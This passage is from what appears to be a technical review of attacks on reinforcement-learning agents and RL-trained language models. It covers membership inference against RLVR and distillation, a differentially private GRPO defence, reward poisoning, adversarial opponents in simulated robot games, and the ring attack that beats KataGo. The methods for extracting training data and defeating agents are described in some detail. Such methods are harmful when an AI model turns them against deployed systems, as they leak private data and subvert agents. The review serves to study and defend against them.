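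The studies also trained for different lengths of time. A full DIBA run made 60 passes through the data, compared with the equivalent of about two for Dai and colleagues, and early in training DIBA itself did little better than guessing. A small amount of RLVR may therefore be hard to detect by any method. The accuracy gap that Dai and colleagues found is weak evidence of a lasting trace, because it is based on 128 questions and its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points. More than half of the increase in the gap came from lower accuracy on the outside questions rather than higher accuracy on the training ones.

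A similar pattern appears in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides each token. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher sees the reference answer but the student does not. On one mathematics model, the likelihood of the reference answers gave an AUC of 0.516, and the average likelihood of the student's own answers was no better, at 0.502.

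Their attack instead compares each token in those answers with the predictions of eight reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data without the record in question. Only 7% of the tokens were more likely under the student than under every reference model, and those tokens held most of the evidence. The mean AUC over 15 models was 0.875. An auditor therefore needs both samples of the model's own answers and a comparison that removes the changes shared by all questions.

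### Differential privacy for GRPO

A developer can limit what any of these audits could find by training with differential privacy. Zhao and colleagues describe what they believe is the first such guarantee for RLVR. It protects each training question and its reference answer as a single record, and it also covers everything generated from the question, including the model's answers and their rewards. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the weights and knows every other training question.

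Each round of training has five steps:

1. The algorithm includes each question at random with a small probability, so that a round contains about 128 of the roughly 7,000 questions.
2. The model writes eight answers to each selected question, and a program scores them.
3. The algorithm combines the gradients from all eight answers into one gradient for the question. If its length exceeds a limit C, the algorithm shrinks it to C.
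4. The algorithm adds up these gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. The algorithm updates the weights with the noisy total.

For GRPO, step 3 limits the combined gradient of all the answers to a question, so one question can change the total by at most C, however many answers the model writes. Limiting each answer's gradient separately would be simpler, but with eight answers per question, removing one question could change the total by 8C, and the same protection would need eight times as much noise. The answers are also not independent, because each one's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group.

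In the mathematics experiments, the total length of the noise was eight to nine times that of the largest possible signal, but the noise was spread over millions of coordinates. With σ = 0.484, its standard deviation in any one direction was only 0.484C, while 128 questions whose gradients all pointed the same way could contribute up to 128C. Real gradients align much less than that, but training can still make progress where the gradients from many questions point towards the same change.

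The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ε = 8. The table shows accuracy, and its last column shows how much of the improvement from ordinary GRPO the private version kept.

| Task | Before training | Private GRPO | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.1% | 51.6% | 85% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 70.7% | 74.3% | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.7% | 71.5% | 45% |

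The percentages for mathematics are high partly because ordinary GRPO added only three to four points. About half of the private model's gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. On CommonsenseQA, where ordinary training added 10.5 points, privacy removed more than half of the gain. A model with more to learn might lose a similar share of its gain in mathematics, but the experiments used only this one small model.

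At ε = 8, the formal protection is weak because it places no limit on membership inference once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 0.03%. Setting ε to 1 gives a meaningful limit, and doing so lowered accuracy on MATH by only about 0.6 points. The stronger setting therefore looks like the better choice for a mathematics model like this one.

Zhao and colleagues did not run a membership attack such as DIBA on the private model. A low score from such an attack would be hard to interpret, because private training on MATH lasted less than one full pass through the questions, and DIBA might find little after so short a run even without the noise. A fair test would compare the private model with an ordinary one trained for the same number of rounds.

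The guarantee also applies to each question rather than each person, so ε for someone who contributed five questions would rise from 8 to as much as 40. It does not cover the trial runs that the researchers used to choose their settings. And it covers only the reinforcement learning data, so a developer could train with this guarantee on harmless facts and still make an email address from earlier training data easier to extract.

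## Which threats come from the network and which from the learning loop

One way to tell whether a weakness comes from the network is to imagine replacing the policy network with a table that lists the action it takes in every true state of the environment. The two agents act identically when nobody interferes, so an attack that works on only one of them depends on the network.

### Replacing the network with a table

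Suppose the table agent reads its observations by comparing each incoming frame with the frame that each true state would produce, then uses the row for the state with the smallest maximum pixel difference. Suppose also that the frames of any two states differ by at least 0.1 at some pixel. A perturbation of 0.001 leaves the incoming frame within 0.001 of the right one and at least 0.099 from all the others, so the agent still finds the right row. To make it choose a wrong row, an attacker would have to change some pixel by at least 0.05, which is 50 times the perturbation that halved many Atari scores.

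A sensor that reports a different legal state misleads the table agent as easily as before. Such false reports misled Zhang and colleagues' grid-crossing agent. Behzadan and Munir describe a similar attack by Clark and colleagues, who used fake ultrasonic pings to change a robot's route. No policy that relies on the sensor alone can tell a well-made fake echo from a real one. A robot's joint readings are a mixed case. A slightly altered angle is usually one the joint could really have, so the table agent takes the right action for a neighbouring position. This does serious harm only where the best action changes sharply between neighbouring positions.

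Most attacks that steal secrets would also work if a table replaced the neural network. A table of optimal actions steers the agent around walls, so the search that Pan and colleagues used could recover much of a floor plan from it. The table is also easy to copy, because an attacker needs to see each row used only once.

If a lookup table replaces the network, whether an attacker can recognise training records depends on how the table was made. A table copied from a trained policy gives the same actions as that policy, so an attack that uses only the agent's actions still works. A table of optimal actions holds no trace of the records. But a table learned from the records would leak, because rows that the records never reached would keep their starting values. The leak therefore comes from learning on a limited set of records, with or without a network.

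| Threat | Table copied from the trained policy | Table of optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes | Removed | Removed |
| Sensor that reports another legal state | Remains | Remains |
| Copying the policy | Remains | Remains |
| Recovering a floor plan | Remains | Largely remains |
| Recognising training records from actions | Remains | Removed |
| Backdoor with an artificial trigger, such as a white square | Removed | Removed |
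| Backdoor triggered by a legal event, such as an opponent's movement | Remains | Removed |

A class of attack can therefore carry over from deep learning to agents even if the network doesn't cause it. Language models are an extreme case. Their true state is the text so far, so a lookup table copied from the model would write out memorised training questions exactly as the model does.

No such table could exist for a real task like Go. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), and nobody can compute optimal play. This rules out the table as a defence, but it matters less for a test of causes, because tables do exist for small tasks such as the grid crossing, and there the result agrees with the thought experiment.

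The objection does limit the conclusion. Any agent for a large task needs some formula to cover states it has never met, and the table can't show whether neural networks are worse at this than other formulas. Logistic regression shares the weakness, so it isn't unique to neural networks, but the choice of formula may still matter. Behzadan and Munir report that, in tests by Pattanaik and colleagues, agents built from radial basis functions withstood adversarial examples better than a variant of DQN did. A radial basis function responds to how close an input is to a reference point, so such an agent works somewhat like a table in which nearby states share entries. Those tests used only two simple control tasks, so they are weak evidence about images.

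### False rewards and altered dynamics

An agent that is still learning receives rewards, and its actions affect what it observes next. An attacker can exploit both, and a fixed classifier has neither. Falsifying rewards is most like flipping labels in a classifier's training set, but the Bellman equation also spreads the effect of a false reward to the estimated value of every state that leads up to it.

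Behzadan and Munir describe a test by Han and colleagues on an agent that protects a computer network from malware. The attacker could flip the sign of up to 5% of the rewards in each training batch, and chose those with the largest effect on the loss. This slowed the agent's learning, but given enough time it still found the optimal actions. Random flips at that rate would have been a weak attack because a reward of r would average 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

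The same budget could do severe damage in the corridor with one fork, where the only reward arrives at one step in 20. An attacker who may alter 5% of the steps can reverse the sign of every reward, making the exit worth −1 and the dead end 0. Any competent learner, whether it uses a network or a table, then learns to turn right, into the dead end.

An attacker may be able to disrupt learning without falsifying anything. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Sarkar and colleagues that delays some rewards or leaves them out. In Atari games it reduced DQN agents to nearly random play, and a targeted version induced the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the chosen states. An agent that receives a reward late credits whatever it was doing when the reward arrived. This weakness comes from the learning loop, since an agent that stored its values in a table instead of a network would make the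 same mistake.

Altering the dynamics means changing what actions do. Suppose someone swaps the corridor's two branches behind the fork during training. The agent's observations and rewards are genuine, and it correctly learns to turn right. Once the branches are back in place, it walks into the dead end every time. Wu and colleagues describe work by Rakhsha and colleagues, who altered rewards and transitions together in grid worlds and forced agents to adopt a chosen policy with relatively small changes. The attack worked on Q-learning and Sarsa agents as well as DQN. Q-learning and Sarsa don't require a neural network, so this is fairly direct evidence that the weakness lies in the learning loop.

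A network can still help the attacker decide what to change. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate a false observation, which leaves the world as it was, from a disturbance that moves the environment into a different real state. They choose the disturbance by following the critic's gradient towards lower value:

η = −ε ∇V(x) / |∇V(x)|

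The simulator then moves to a state that would produce the observation x + η, so that the agent trains on difficult situations. If the critic is right, the new state really is worse, and an agent that used a table instead of a neural network would struggle there too. But the gradient may lead to a state that the critic merely undervalues, much as an adversarial example fools a classifier. The agent may still do well there, because its actor chooses the actions.

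### Opponents that only make legal moves

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game. The attacker can only move that player's body and cannot tamper with the victim's observations, rewards or weights. As in learned observation attacks, the attacker trains against the victim's fixed policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

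The victims were simulated robots that had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps by self-play, in which an agent plays against versions of its opponent that are also learning. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 2.9% as many, and their reward depended only on whether they won or lost.

In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker never stood up and instead fell to the ground in a contorted position. It won 86% of games because the runner usually fell over without being touched.

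Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the part of its observation that shows the opponent at a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but did worse than before against a normal blocker, which now won 78%. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins by affecting what the runner observes rather than by physically getting in its way.

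The attack was less reliable in other games. In a sumo contest between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of games against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, less than normal opponents managed. It did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer readings, 15 instead of 24. But the ants' four-legged bodies are also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of readings.

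### Do unusual activations explain the defeats?

Gleave and colleagues recorded the 128 activations in the two hidden layers of the victim's network to see how the adversary affects it. They fitted a statistical model to the activations recorded against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations were against other opponents. Those recorded against the adversary were the least probable, which might suggest that the adversary wins by causing activations unlike those the network produces in normal play.

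The controls suggest that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the victims' losses. An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable as the adversary's, yet it won less than 1% of games in sumo and *You Shall Not Pass*. In humanoid sumo, two of the normal opponents also produced activations as unusual as the random opponent's. The victims could apparently handle most unfamiliar situations, but the adversary had found specific ones they couldn't handle.

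In the table test, a table copied from the victim would take the same actions and lose the same games, because the attacker falsifies nothing and every position is a true state. A table of optimal actions would resist the attack, but one learned by self-play might not, since self-play rarely includes an opponent lying in a heap. The weakness is bad actions in states that training hardly covered. The training loop determines which states those are, and the network determines how badly the agent guesses in them.

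Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A victim trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal opponents. Training against both kinds of opponent raised the normal opponent's win rate to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained victims at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original victim, though they won by lying down and tripping the runner, which is closer to ordinary play.

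### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so stronger agents might have been safe. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead through moves, and with enough search it is far better than any human. The attacker could only play legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights.

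The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

The second adversary was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it found a weakness that is harder to fix. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end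 home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by being better at Go in general.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used the trick against several other Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated between attack and retraining for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which slides small filters across the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

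| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
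| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the stone-gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained on, and some new attacks became less effective when the program searched further. But every defended program often lost to at least one new adversary, and the attacks on the retrained programs used only a fraction of the computing power that went into training them.

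The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is either this style of self-play training or deep learning more generally. Self-play could be part of the cause, because an agent that never builds or attacks such rings gets no practice with them. But it can't be all of it, since the retrained programs had plenty of practice and still lost to rings with a slightly different shape inside, a difference people find trivial. That failure to generalise points to the network, or at least to the way it learns from examples.

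Wang and colleagues found a possible location for the error by comparing KataGo's activations on a ring position and on a position that differed by one stone and had no ring. A few channels in layer 26 differed sharply, and retraining on ring positions changed the same channels. This shows where the network represents the mistake, but a lookup table trained by self-play could contain the same mistake without a neural network.

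### When a new attack adds a danger

Inherited attacks are the baseline for judging attacks specific to reinforcement learning. Small perturbations already ruin an undefended policy, so a new attack adds danger only if it does more harm than an inherited attack with the same access and budget, or if it succeeds with less access.

Go allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of threat. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Lan and colleagues that resembles an adversarial example. It adds two chosen moves to the board that barely affect who is winning but make KataGo play badly when it searches fewer than 50 positions. The attacker must be able to edit the game, and anyone who can do that has easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. The ring attack needs only legal moves and works against far more search, so it clearly adds to what an attacker can do.

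The blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* is a realistic threat solely because it doesn't need to edit the runner's observations. An attacker who could edit them might do as much harm, but other players and pedestrians can't edit anyone's observations.

Learned observation attacks are harder to assign to either the network or the learning loop. A learned attack did far more harm to the Ant robot than a gradient attack with the same ε because it planned across steps, which an attacker has no reason to do against a classifier. But the gradient attack needs access to the victim's weights, while the learned attack needs many practice episodes with the victim.

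The evidence doesn't support ranking poisoned rewards against poisoned observations. A fair test would compare them on the same agent, altering the same share of training steps. In experiments that Behzadan and Munir review, DQN agents in Pong and Breakout recovered when an attacker perturbed each training frame with a probability of 20% or 40%, but not at 80% or 100%. The malware agent recovered from 5% of false rewards. The tasks differ, and reversing a reward is hardly the same amount of tampering as perturbing a frame.

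### How two surveys sort the threats

Behzadan and Munir classify attacks mainly by the part of the agent they enter through, and also record the attacker's aim and knowledge. Wu and colleagues (October 2025) sort attacks by whether the attacker perturbs the state, action, reward or model.

| Threat | Behzadan and Munir | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to a frame | Sensors | State, under observations |
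| Altered dynamics | Environment | State, under environment |
| False reward | Reward signal | Reward, but also listed under environment |
| Swapped action | Actuator | Action |
| Copying the policy | Confidentiality | Model |
| Opponent with legal moves | Environment | No class of its own |
| Leak of training data | Confidentiality | No class |

Behzadan and Munir's scheme is useful for deciding what to guard, but it groups together threats that have different causes. A tiny pixel perturbation and a fake ultrasonic echo both enter through the sensors, but a better network might stop the first and could not stop the second. An opponent's odd behaviour and a moved obstacle both enter through the environment, but only the opponent can respond to what the agent does.

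Wu and colleagues' classification of attacks obscures what an attacker needs to carry them out. They define attacks on the model as changes to its structure or weights, but they include copying the model, which changes neither and may require only observation. They also discuss training against competing agents as a defence but have no category for attacks by opposing agents. Their "state" category combines attacks that falsify the agent's view of, for example, a ball in a game with attacks that change how the ball actually moves. A filter that restores the original image would help against the first kind but not the second, because there the image is already correct.
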